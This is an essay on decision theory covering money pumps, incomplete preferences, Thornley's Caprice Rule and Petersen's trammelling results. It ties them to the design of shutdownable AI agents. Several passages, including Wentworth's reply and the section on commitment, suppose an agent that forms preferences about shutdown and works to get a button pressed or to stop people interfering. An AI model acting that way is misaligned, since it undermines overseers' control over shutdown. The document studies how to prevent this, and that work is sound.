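Money-pump arguments are meant to establish completeness, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. One is that an agent with incomplete preferences won't follow a policy of refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley thinks a capable agent would have good reason to follow this policy, since it prevents exploitation and never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

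He proves this last point by contradiction. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It looked ahead before turning down X, so at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Now suppose the policy forces the agent to act against a preference by excluding Y, although the agent prefers Y to Z. The policy excludes Y only if the agent prefers X to Y, so by transitivity the agent also prefers X to Z. Both options are therefore worse than X, which contradicts the claim that at least one is not.

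The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards. A surprise can make the policy impossible to follow. For example, the agent might trade A for B, and someone might then confiscate B and leave it with a choice between A− and A−−. It must then accept something worse than A, but this happens because it didn't foresee the confiscation, not because its preferences are incomplete.

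A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* offered as a counterexample a theorem based on the absence of money pumps. It concerns an agent that assigns a price, positive or negative, to every switch from one possible world to another. If no one can make an overall profit by leading the agent round a loop of switches, and it would pay to move from one world to a second and from the second to a third, then it won't move from the third back to the first unless someone pays it. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. By the end of the exchange they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by leaving out the assumption of completeness.

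### When the agent doesn't know which offers are coming

Wentworth's practical objection to the Caprice Rule is that real agents often don't know what they will be offered. In the sweetening pump, the agent has to make the first trade because it knows that someone will then offer it A+. But when someone proposes swapping mushroom for anchovy, the pair with the pizza can't be sure that anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth suspects the rule looks good mainly because small decision trees are a poor model of realistic environments.

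Thornley replied by extending the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose that if the agent trades A for B, there is a 50% chance that it will then be able to trade B for A+. Let *p* be the probability that it would take A+ if it had the chance. At node 1, the agent is choosing between A and a lottery:

- A+ with probability 0.5*p*;
- B with probability 1 − 0.5*p*.

The agent trades if it prefers the lottery to A and keeps A if it prefers A. If it has no preference, it can do either, and Thornley holds that neither choice is dominated. The same method works in larger trees, where the agent predicts what it would do at each later node, calculates the lottery that each present option leads to, and compares these lotteries.

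The agent's predictions might be wrong, or it might not look ahead at all. Thornley argues that neither failure gives the agent a reason to complete its preferences. Missing A+ won't lead the agent to change its preferences if it doesn't know it could have had A+. He compares the agent to a person who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. But a designer or a training process might respond to the loss by changing the agent's preferences, so his reply applies only to pressure from the agent itself.

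The policy about past options also needs less foresight than the one about future options. The agent can refuse A− after giving up A just by remembering that it once had A, but it has to forecast future offers to give up A for the sake of a later A+. Wentworth's objection is therefore much stronger against the policy about future options.

### Whether to judge dominance by lotteries or state by state

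Another commenter argued that Thornley's extension still lets the agent pursue a dominated strategy. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and the lottery, so it keeps A. It could instead trade A for B and then take A+ if the offer comes. If the offer comes, the agent ends up with A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't, the agent ends up with B, which is no worse than A. Trading therefore dominates keeping A. The commenter added that someone who kept A would regret it on learning that they could have had A+.

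On Thornley's definition, one strategy dominates another only if the agent prefers the lottery the first leads to over the lottery the second leads to. His example is an agent that cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. It gives them weights between 0.4 and 0.6 that add up to 1. It prefers one option to another only if the first scores at least as well on every such weighting and better on some. If *p* is 0.2, the lottery gives a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B.

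| Option | Love | Money | Score if love has weight 0.6 | Score if love has weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Lottery | 9 | 1.1 | 5.84 | 4.26 |

The lottery is better than A on one weighting and worse on the other, so the agent has a preferential gap between them. Keeping A seems reasonable, since trading would probably cost the agent all its money. If the chance of getting A+ were higher than about 77%, the lottery would be better on both weightings, and the agent would have to trade.

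Thornley also argues that the commenter's standard leads to cyclic preferences. We can see this by comparing four options whose results depend on which of two states obtains, where B+ is a slightly improved version of B:

| Option | Result in state 1 | Result in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| First gamble | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Second gamble | A− | B+ |

Each option is better than the one below it in one state, and there is a gap between their results in the other state. The second gamble compares with B for certain in the same way. An agent that judged dominance state by state would therefore prefer each option to the next and the last to the first. The same two states work for every comparison, although the commenter suspected that the cycle depended on changing them.

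*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more modest principle, that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. It argues that any plausible decision theory that follows this principle and allows incomplete preferences violates transitivity. It also argues that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences.

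This seems to me a good reason to judge dominance by lotteries. It would be odd to give an agent circular preferences to protect it from possibly missing a benefit. But if the agent keeps A half the time and the offer of A+ would come half the time, then in a quarter of cases it misses a chance of A+ that trading would have given it.

This uncertainty doesn't affect the souring pump, because the agent knows both offers in advance. A Caprice agent given only a choice between A− and B might take either. But if it has already turned down A, it always keeps B.

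## The argument that adopting a rule of choice is forming a preference

A short argument concludes that an agent that follows the Caprice Rule comes to prefer B to A− once it has turned down A:

1. To prefer X to Y is to reliably choose X in a choice between the two.
2. After refusing A, the agent reliably chooses B over A−.
3. That is a choice between B and A−, whatever came before it.
4. So, after refusing A, the agent prefers B to A−.

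The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 only describes the rule. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to deny either that preference is reliable choice (premise 1) or that the agent's history is irrelevant (premise 3).

Thornley accepts much of this. In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, he agreed that if preferring X to Y just means reliably choosing X over Y, then modifying the policy amounts to forming a preference. He added that a change of policy need not create a preference on the payment account, because the policy concerns only which option the agent picks. He thought this more demanding definition might better suit the debate, which is about whether capable agents will become expected utility maximisers.

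### A choice with and without a history

If we offer the agent B and A− before it has refused anything, it sometimes takes B and sometimes A−. So its disposition to take B is conditional on having turned down A.

The agent makes the opposite choice if it has a different history. Suppose it starts with B+, a slightly improved version of B, and trades it for A−. Someone then offers the agent B. Since B is worse than the B+ it gave up, the agent refuses and keeps A−.

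| Agent | B or A−, nothing refused | B or A−, after refusing A | B or A−, after refusing B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B to A− | B | B | B |
| Has a gap and tosses a coin | Either | Either | Either |
| Has a gap and refuses anything worse than what it turned down | Either | B | A− |

If history is irrelevant to what counts as a choice between B and A−, then the agent in the last row prefers B to A− after one series of offers and A− to B after another. Two copies of it, with the same goals and rule, would disagree about which option is better just because they had received different offers. It seems more natural to say that the copies rank the options the same way but have turned down different ones.

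The agent's next choice supports this. Suppose it has refused A and holds B, and someone offers it A again. The rule lets it accept, though it would not let it trade B for A−. We might expect an agent that had come to think highly of B to refuse A too. This agent has believed all along that A− is worse than A, and that belief explains its behaviour.

Petersen, who argues that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies, offers another reason to doubt premise 3. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an agent that knows which offers are coming chooses between whole plans. In the souring pump, it rejects the plan of trading twice because A is available. When it later keeps B, it is carrying out a decision it made while comparing three possible results rather than two.

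This reply doesn't work if the offer of A− comes as a surprise. The agent gave up A for B expecting no further offers, and must now choose between B and A−. Petersen accepts that a rule that takes account of past options can then make the agent pick one of two options it can't compare. So premise 3 is more plausible for an agent with poor foresight than for one that planned the whole sequence.

The premise also becomes more plausible the longer the agent remembers its refusals. Suppose it turned down A on Monday, and on Friday someone who doesn't know this offers it B or A−. It may take either if it treats each day's trading as separate, but if it never forgets, it takes B on Friday and on every later occasion when the rule allows it. The agent would have taken either if it hadn't refused A, but it will never be in that position again. An observer who met it only after Monday would see what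 premise 1 requires for a preference.

### Two ways to describe the dependence on history

We could say that "A− after refusing A" and "A− with nothing refused" are different options. The agent has a preferential gap between B and "A− with nothing refused", but it prefers "B after refusing A" to "A− after refusing A". On this description, its preferences stay the same whatever offers it receives.

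People often redescribe their options like this. John Broome discusses an example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice might reply that staying at home is cowardly only if he could have gone mountaineering, so staying at home counts as two different options, depending on whether mountaineering was available. Broome points out that if every such difference counted, any pattern of choices would pass as consistent. He therefore treats options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

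By that standard, an agent that cares only about money has no grounds for the finer description. A− gives it $1 whether or not it once refused $2. A person might feel foolish about having refused the $2, which would make a difference to her, but we have no reason to attribute such a feeling to the agent. Thornley also rejects the finer description. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he says that we should hold the objects of an agent's preferences fixed when we ask whether a utility function could represent the agent.

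His own framework makes this harder than it sounds. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, so one in which the agent refuses A and then takes A− is a different trajectory from one in which it just takes A−. But this finer description conflicts with POST, which requires a gap between every two trajectories of different length. B is short and A− is long. The agent chooses between the trajectories that include a refusal of A only after refusing A, and it then always picks the short one. If preference is reliable choice, it prefers a short trajectory to a long one. A designer who adopts the finer description therefore gets an agent with stable preferences, including some that the shutdown proposal was meant to rule out.

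The alternative is to keep the options as they are and tie preferences to situations. If the agent has refused A, it prefers B to A−. If it has refused B+, it prefers A− to B. If it has refused neither, it has a preferential gap between the two. This describes the agent's behaviour accurately, and a designer needs to know which situation the agent is in to predict what it will do next.

If an agent's preferences in a situation are just whatever it reliably picks there, preferences become much less useful. We normally use someone's preferences to predict what she will do in a new situation, and we can't do that if she may have new preferences when she gets there. A choice policy already specifies what the agent picks in each situation, so a list of its preferences would only repeat the policy, leaving out the probabilities of its choices where it isn't reliable. A new rule would then bring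 new preferences, but only because we have defined preferences as reliable choices.

The two descriptions also differ on when the agent forms the new preference. On the finer description of options, the agent acquires all its history-dependent preferences when it adopts the rule, even if nobody ever offers it a trade. If preferences belong to situations, it comes to prefer B to A− when it later refuses A. The four-step argument relies on the second description, since its conclusion is about the agent after the refusal. It therefore shows at most that following the rule leads to new preferences, not that adopting the rule is forming one.

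### The argument under other definitions of preference

Even someone who grants that history is irrelevant might question premise 1, that preference is reliable choice. Replacing reliable choice with willingness to trade, which is what matters on Wentworth's account, doesn't help them resist the conclusion. After refusing A, the agent won't trade B for A−. If it temporarily held A− and were offered B, it would accept, because the rule forbids it to settle for A−. So the agent prefers B to A− by this test too.

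As for the payment account, Thornley suggested that the policy affects only what the agent picks, not whether it will pay to shift probability. Another commenter asked whether this would leave the agent open to a probabilistic money pump. In the souring pump, we could replace the choice between B and A− with a choice between two lotteries that mix them in different proportions. If the agent had no inclination to avoid the lottery with more A−, it would usually end up with A−, having given up A.

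We can check this with the earlier agent whose two utility functions conflict. A is worth 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, A− is worth 9 and −1, and B is worth 0 and 10. The agent has refused A and now faces a lottery with a 95% chance of A−. It can switch to a more even lottery by giving up one unit on each function. B− and A−− are B and A− with that unit subtracted from each function.

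| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A, already refused | 10 | 0 |
| Free: A− with probability 0.95, B with probability 0.05 | 8.55 | −0.45 |
| Paid: A−− with probability 0.5, B− with probability 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The rule excludes the free lottery because it is worse than A on both functions, and allows the paid lottery because it is better than A on the second. The agent therefore has to pay. If it had never refused A, it could have taken either lottery, because each is better than the other on one function. So in this case the rule does make the agent give something up to shift probability from A− to B.

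But it does so only in a narrow range of cases. The free lottery is worse than A when the chance of A− is above 10/11 (about 91%). If the free lottery were an even mixture, it would score 4.5 on both functions, and the agent wouldn't have to pay anything to improve its chance of B. An agent that really preferred B to A− would pay a small enough price in every such case. So the rule-following agent has part of what the payment account requires. A POST-agent instead ranks lotteries by comparing them conditional on each time of shutdown, so it might not behave like this at all.

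The calculation is also a partial answer to the commenter. The agent won't accept a lottery that is nearly certain to give it A−, but it might accept one with a 90% chance of A−, which scores 8.1 and 0.1. Nine times out of ten, it will be worse off than if it had kept A. This counts as a loss if we judge dominance state by state, but not on Thornley's definition, because the small chance of B makes the lottery slightly better than A on the second function.

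If a preference is a ranking that explains choice, the argument fails at premise 1. A designer could write the agent's two utility functions in one part of its program and keep a list of refused options in another. When the agent refuses an option, the program adds it to the list and leaves the utility functions unchanged. The agent takes B because of the list, so its choice is no evidence that it ranks B above A−.

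### Whether the Caprice Rule adds preferences as it goes

Soon after Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, a commenter asked whether it just modifies the agent's preferences towards completeness. The commenter argued that every time the agent faces a decision where it lacks a preference, it adds a new one, along with any others that this implies. The agent would then expect to complete its preferences anyway, so it would be no surprise if it had no objection to completing them in advance by contract. The commenter called the agent "lazy", as programmers use the word for a program that puts off computing a value until it needs it.

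Thornley agreed that the rule modifies preferences over time, but said they would become complete only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options. Depending on the details, this might take a very long time or never happen. He said the agent wouldn't mind completing its preferences now because replacing a gap with a strict preference won't lead it to do anything it currently ranks below an alternative, not because it expects to complete them eventually.

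This concession seems too generous if the charge is that every choice adds a preference. Under the Caprice Rule, an agent that takes B over A− when it has no other options doesn't have to take B the next time. Because it turned down A−, it must avoid anything worse than A−, but A− isn't worse than itself. The rule constrains later choices only through strict preferences the agent already has. For example, turning down A affects how the agent treats A− because it prefers A to A−. A lazy program, by contrast, computes a value once and then keeps it.

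The discussion later moved to whether an agent could avoid money pumps by planning and yet not look as if it had changed its preferences. The commenter who had argued for judging dominance state by state now thought that the Caprice Rule amounts to choosing the best plan and then carrying it out without reconsidering. This person compared it to "updateless" choice, in which an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it learned where it would end up. Another participant replied that this trick recovers most of the behaviour we would see from an expected utility maximiser anyway, and asked for an example that meets three conditions:

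- someone could exploit the agent if it simply acted on its preferences at each step;
- the agent can avoid this by planning, without modifying its preferences;
- we can't then represent it as having modified its preferences in the relevant way.

The first commenter conceded that an agent with cyclic preferences looks like an expected utility maximiser once it has picked a plan, but thought a known argument about the independence axiom might meet all three conditions. Independence requires that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The money pump against agents that violate independence exploits how they respond to new information, so it might be a special case.

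Thornley answered with the example of an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and also prefers X−, a slightly worse version of X, to Y. It trades X for Z, then Z for Y, and is then offered X− for Y. If the agent has planned to avoid ending up with X−, it keeps Y. If it faced the same two options with no earlier trades, it would take X−. To fit both choices, a utility function would have to rank Y above X− and X− above Y, so no utility function represents the agent.

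This answer doesn't carry over directly to an agent with gaps. With no history, our agent takes either B or A−, and after refusing A it takes B. A utility function that gives B and A− the same value permits both, since an indifferent agent may break ties however it likes. To rule out every utility function, we need more of the agent's choices:

- given A and A−, it always takes A;
- given A and B, it may take either;
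- given A− and B, it may take either.

As in the proof about complete preferences, no utility function fits all three. So the agent meets the participant's three conditions, provided we can watch what it does when it has no relevant history. If it permanently remembers refusing A, we would have to restart it or ask what it would have done without that memory.

### What a single history can show

The first commenter meant something weaker by "representable", namely that a utility-maximising agent with the same model of the world could have produced any single sequence of actions that the Caprice agent produces. Thornley offered a counterexample in which an agent trades A for B, trades B for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. The Caprice Rule allows all this, but an agent with complete preferences that takes each trade on its merits would have to be indifferent between A and B to make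 the first two trades, and would then have to accept B+.

The commenter replied that an agent might rank A highest and know that it could get back to A. Such an agent could trade A for B and back again, since nothing requires it to take the shortest route. This seems right about a single history, because we can usually find a ranking that puts whatever the agent ends up with on top. But Thornley was right that the policy as a whole is different. If we restart the Caprice agent and make the same offers, it may well finish with B+. If we then offer it only A and B, it may take either. An agent that ranks A highest would not finish with B+, and would always take A over B.

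Thornley later called what happens in a money pump "functional completing". In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he explains that an agent that ends up with A or B in the souring pump acts as if it were indifferent between them and preferred both to A−. More generally, suppose an agent picks only from the options to which it prefers no other available option. We can then interpret it as indifferent between those options and as preferring them to the rest.

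The agent's next choice can contradict this interpretation. Suppose that, after refusing A and keeping B, the agent can swap B for A+. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would always accept, since A+ is better than A. The actual agent may accept or refuse. We can explain a refusal by assigning it new complete preferences, on which it is indifferent between A+ and B, but then we are revising our account of its preferences to fit its choices. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* argues more broadly that the axioms of ordinal utility theory, including completeness, define a model of choice rather than preferences, and that incomplete preferences are still preferences. Fitting a complete ranking to some of an agent's choices therefore doesn't show that the agent has complete preferences.

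Petersen makes a similar point using the philosopher Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require and those it actually makes. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict what it will reach, but this doesn't show that it had to go that way, because its behaviour afterwards doesn't determine what its preferences permitted beforehand.

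Wentworth replied that, for the shutdown problem, he doesn't think he cares about the difference between what is mandatory and what the agent actually chooses. If an agent starts by picking a plan that involves the button being pressed, and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, it may work to get the button pressed and stop anyone from preventing it. This would still be a problem even if the agent could equally well have picked another plan.

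Suppose someone puts a fence across the mule's path when it is halfway to the hay. A mule that prefers hay will try to get round the fence, but one that merely picked hay may turn round and walk to the water. Both had been walking in a predictable direction. Wentworth's worry applies to an agent that would try hard to get round the fence, and we can't tell whether an agent would do so from its walk alone, or from the fact that it follows a plan.

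### Whether resolute choice goes against preference or reshapes it

Philosophers debated a similar question long before anyone applied it to shutdown. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its earlier plan even when it would have chosen differently without one. Philosophers still disagree about what such an agent prefers at that point.

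On one view, which Petersen associates with David Gauthier, the agent still prefers to deviate from its plan and acts against that preference. On another, which fits some of what McClennen says, adopting a plan changes how the agent evaluates its later options, so that by the time it acts it prefers to follow the plan. Both views cause trouble for anyone who uses resolute choice to defend cyclic preferences. If the agent keeps its preference for X− over Y and takes Y anyway, it takes the option it regards as worse. If its plan has led it to prefer Y, it escapes the money pump by giving up one of the preferences that resolute choice was supposed to defend.

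Gustafsson presses the first problem in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise a different doubt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They suggest that defenders of resolute choice may not be assuming that the agent is free, at later choice points, to act on the preferences it has then. If so, the defenders are answering a different question from their critics, who ask what a free agent should do at those points.

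One participant in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* didn't see why acting against a preference should count as a drawback. The resolute agent can't be money-pumped, and resolute agents do well in other problems, such as Newcomb's. There, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a smaller sum on the table. An agent that sticks to its plan to leave the smaller sum tends to end up richer, even though taking both would always add that sum at the moment of choice.

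If the agent has a preferential gap, we don't have to settle this dispute first. Thornley says that the past plan serves only as a tiebreaker. The agent doesn't have to overrule a preference to keep B, so we can explain how it does so without supposing that the plan has given it a new preference.

This weakens one argument that adopting a rule of choice is forming a preference. When someone on a diet refuses a cake she wanted yesterday, we may suspect that she has come to prefer being healthy, because her restraint would otherwise be puzzling. But an agent that keeps B in a money pump isn't showing restraint, because it would have been content with B if it had chosen by tossing a coin, and a plan is just another way of choosing.

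### Commitment

Ruth Chang thinks that people can do more than break ties. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good, so a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and *Hard Choices* (2017), she asks what a person can do when their existing reasons don't favour either option. The person can pick one arbitrarily, drift into one because it is easier or other people expect it, or commit to one. On Chang's view, committing to an option gives the person a new reason to choose it, and they may then have most reason to do so.

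Suppose a woman can't rank a career in law against one in philosophy. If she tosses a coin and becomes a philosopher, she has no more reason than before to favour philosophy, but committing to it would give her more reason. She may then turn down a law firm that offers slightly more money, and make sacrifices to stay in philosophy. On most of the definitions we have considered, she has come to prefer philosophy by an act of will, without discovering that it was better.

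Chang's account therefore supports part of the equivalence, since settling a choice that your preferences left open can be a way of forming a preference. But it also suggests that forming a preference takes more than adopting a rule of choice. A person who has committed to B will normally refuse both A and A−, whether or not she once turned A down. The agent in the souring pump refuses only A−, and only because it remembers turning A down. Its rule protects it from a loss but gives it no reason to favour B as such.

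A designer could build something closer to commitment. After choosing between A and B, the agent might add a bonus to the value of whichever it picked, on every one of its utility functions. If it picked B and the bonus was large enough, it would then prefer B to A, resist offers of A and give something up to keep B. It would avoid the souring pump just as the Caprice agent does, and the two agents would make the same choices there whenever the Caprice agent picked B. They would behave differently once someone offered A again. So avoiding exploitation doesn't require anything like Chang's commitments, and an agent that did make them could acquire a preference about when it shuts down.

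### Whether a preference can form without a change of policy

If changing a policy and forming a preference were the same thing, no preference could form while the policy stayed the same. In the four-step argument, the agent adopts its rule and later refuses A. According to the argument, it now prefers B to A− and didn't before. But its policy hasn't changed, since the policy always specified taking B in this situation. So anyone who accepts the argument must deny that preferences change only when policies do.

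Learning can have the same effect. Suppose the coffee-fetching agent, which had no preference between the two cups, learns that the left cup's coffee is fresh and the right cup's is an hour old. It begins to take the left cup every time, and would pay a little to make sure of getting it. It has a new preference between the cups, but if its policy was always to get the freshest coffee it knew about, the policy hasn't changed. We could also say that the agent always preferred fresh coffee and has only learned which cup it is in. As with Maurice, whether the preference is new depends on how finely we describe the options.

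A preference may also concern things the agent will never be able to choose. A person who hears about a friend's wedding on another continent can come to prefer that it stays dry for the wedding, without changing what she would do in any situation she will face. A policy that covers only the situations an agent may face leaves such preferences out. Defenders of a behavioural definition can reply that she would choose dry weather if she could. This extends the policy to imaginary situations, and there may be no fact about what an artificial agent would do in a situation so unlike any it was trained for.

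Cases where a preference between available options forms without any change in what the agent would do are harder to find. The lawyer who drifted into her job and later came to prefer it still goes to the same office every morning. But she might now refuse a slightly better offer from elsewhere that she would once have considered, or accept a pay cut to stay. Similarly, an agent that has always taken B to break a tie might come to rank B above A−. If we record only its choices between the two, we will mistake the tie-breaking rule for a preference and then miss the change when a preference forms.

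## How far the rule makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete

We can ask how much a rule of choice restricts an agent without first settling what a preference is. Suppose an agent with preferential gaps follows a rule that keeps it out of money pumps. After years of choices, it might behave just like an agent whose preferences never had gaps. Sami Petersen calls this the "Trammelling Concern" and tries to answer it with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

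### Trees and plans

Petersen represents the agent's situation as a decision tree, a finite set of nodes of three kinds. At a choice node, the agent picks which node comes next. At a natural node, something outside the agent's control determines which node comes next, and the agent assigns probabilities to the possibilities. A terminal node ends the tree and fixes the outcome. The definition also specifies the initial node, the immediate successors of each node, and which states of the world remain possible at each node.

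A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it may still reach. Where the tree has natural nodes, the plan is a set of conditionals for how to continue after each possible outcome. The agent compares whole plans, so it can reject a plan because of where it leads, even if it has no objection to any single step.

Petersen begins by assuming only that the agent's preferences are "Suzumura consistent", not that they are transitive. Suzumura consistency means that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it must not strictly prefer Z to X, and the same goes for longer chains. Preferences meet this condition if and only if filling in their gaps could produce a complete and transitive ranking.

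*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposes a choice rule for agents like this, called Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates any option if it prefers another available one. If it is indifferent between a remaining option and an eliminated one, it eliminates the remaining option too. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z. Ordinary maximality permits Z, but Strong Maximality doesn't, because the agent is indifferent between Z and Y, which it has already eliminated. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

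If preferences are transitive, this example can't arise, because an agent that prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z must also prefer X to Z. The two rules therefore permit the same options among A, A− and B.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen adapts Bradley's rule to sequences of choices. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), a plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node;
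- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

Condition (b) only breaks ties between plans that the agent's current preferences allow, so DSM never makes the agent choose against a preference. Condition (b) has much the same effect as the part of the Caprice Rule that concerns past options.

We can apply DSM to the souring pump, in which the agent may trade A for B and then B for A−. The tree contains three plans:

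| Plan | Outcome | At node 1 | At node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | Permitted | No longer available |
| Trade, then keep B | B | Permitted | Permitted |
| Trade, then trade again | A− | Excluded by (a), because the agent prefers A | Excluded by (b) |

The rule leaves the agent's choice open at node 1 but requires it to keep B at node 2. Condition (a) would permit either option there, because the agent has a gap between B and A−. But only keeping B was part of a plan that was permissible at the start.

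If we add a third node, where an agent that has kept B can swap it for A, the agent may accept or refuse, since one plan ends in A and the other in B. DSM restricts only what the agent ends up with, so an agent that can always swap A for B and back may do so as often as the tree allows.

### What the rule guarantees

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing money pump works on it either. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent with both properties is invulnerable, although any opportunistic agent is already unexploitable.

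His first result is that a Suzumura consistent agent that looks only at the present choice and applies Strong Maximality is unexploitable if the tree involves no uncertainty. A forcing pump would have to lead the agent through a series of strict preferences to something worse than its starting point, and Suzumura consistency rules out such a cycle. But the agent might still trade twice in the souring pump, because its preferences permit both trades.

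To get opportunism, Petersen uses an agent that looks ahead. The agent can be "naive" in the technical sense, which means that at every node it picks a currently permissible plan and starts on it, but can reconsider at the next node. Under certainty, a plan is permissible for this agent at the start if and only if the rest of the plan is permissible at each later node the plan reaches. The agent can therefore reach all the strongly maximal outcomes in the tree and no others.

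The proof covers both directions. If no plan available at the start beats a given plan, none of the plans still available at a later node beats it either. If some plan did beat it at the start, and the agent reached its present node by following a permissible plan, the rest of that permissible plan is still available, and condition (b) favours it.

With natural nodes in the tree, the same result needs three assumptions:

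- **Material Planning:** the agent evaluates a plan by averaging over the ways that chance may turn out, weighted by probability.
- **Preference Stability:** its ranking of plans doesn't change as it moves through the tree.
- **Plan-Independent Probabilities:** the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Given these assumptions, if the agent would prefer to act differently after some possible event, changing that part of the plan accordingly improves the whole plan. So if the agent prefers no other plan at the start, following its plan will never require it to do something it then ranks below an alternative.

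The third assumption fails when someone predicts the agent's behaviour and acts on the prediction, for example by filling a transparent box only if the agent would respond to a full box in a certain way. Petersen shows that an agent doesn't need this assumption if it combines DSM with backward induction. At a tie, the agent splits the problem into parts, solves each assuming it will pick a particular option, and compares the solutions. Strong Maximality alone isn't enough because backward induction compares options locally, and A− survives a comparison with B alone but not one that includes A.

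These results seem to conflict with Thornley's view that agents with gaps must be resolute to avoid money pumps. Much of the difference is verbal. Petersen's naive agent may reconsider at every node, but condition (b) makes it take account of plans it could have followed earlier. Gustafsson objected to taking account of such plans, saying that only what the agent can still reach should matter.

Petersen has since continued this work in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the paper characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule of its type for an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences. A designer who wants to preserve gaps in the agent's preferences should look for a permissive rule, since it fixes no more picks than necessary.

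### Trammelling when the agent foresees its choices

The concern is that an agent following DSM will, after enough varied choices, come to behave like an agent with complete preferences that always takes an optimal option. Petersen defines trammelling as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

By this definition, no trammelling occurs in the souring pump. Before the agent does anything, the permissible outcomes are A and B. If it trades, it can no longer get A, but only because it gave A up. It won't take A− at node 2, but A− wasn't permissible at node 1 either. Petersen and Eric Chen argue in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the same holds in general when the agent knows its decision tree. Later choices are part of the tree, so the rule already excluded at the start anything it excludes later. They offer this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

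A commenter asked for a tree in which no agent with complete preferences would behave like an agent with gaps. Petersen's example has the agent choose between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keep both of the things it chose. It can end up with four pairs:

- A and A+;
- A and B;
- B+ and A+;
- B+ and B.

The agent won't choose A and then B, because it could have a better version of each. It may choose any of the other three pairs: A and A+, B+ and A+, or B+ and B. An agent with complete preferences that values the two items separately can't permit the same three. If it will take A+ second, it can permit either option in the first choice only if it is indifferent between A and B+. If it took B+ first, it can permit either option in the second choice only if it is indifferent between A+ and B. But it prefers B+ to B and A+ to A, so it would then prefer B+ to A, which contradicts its indifference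 between them.

Petersen extends the argument to uncertainty by treating an unknown offer as a natural node. The agent may then reach a node where it reliably picks one of two options it can't rank, but only because it could earlier have followed a plan it preferred to the other.

How often this happens depends on what the agent expected. Suppose the agent can trade A for B, after which someone will offer it A− with probability *q*. If it plans to accept, it is choosing a lottery between A− and B. On the two conflicting utility functions used earlier, this lottery is worse than A only if the chance of A− is above about 91%. If *q* is 0.5, DSM permits the plan, so the agent may take A− after giving up A. DSM therefore determines fewer of the agent's choices under uncertainty than it does in the original souring pump.

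### Trammelling when an offer comes as a surprise

The argument from foresight fails if the agent never considered a possibility. Petersen calls this unawareness. The agent assigns no probability to a later offer, rather than a low one, and believes that a node is terminal when it is another choice node.

Sometimes the tree grows without adding any new outcomes. For example, an agent that chose A over B might find that it can still swap A for B. Petersen proves that, if the tree has no natural nodes, the agent's choice remains arbitrary in such cases. The outcome it was heading for is still available, and no new outcome has appeared that could beat it.

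The tree may also gain new outcomes. For example, an agent that has chosen B over A may get an unexpected offer of A−. Petersen extends DSM to cover this case by joining the two trees and applying condition (b) to the whole. The agent then keeps B, because A beats A− in the combined tree. Petersen counts this as trammelling, because the agent never compared all three options when it made its plan.

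He adds transitivity because Suzumura consistency alone isn't enough to keep the agent opportunistic as the decision tree grows. Without transitivity, the agent might arbitrarily take an option that it later has reason to regret and that any agent with complete preferences would have avoided.

Two results limit the trammelling. The first is that the agent still chooses arbitrarily among options with gaps between them if it prefers no other option to any of them, inside or outside the tree. This is because the rule can count against an option only if the agent prefers some other option to it.

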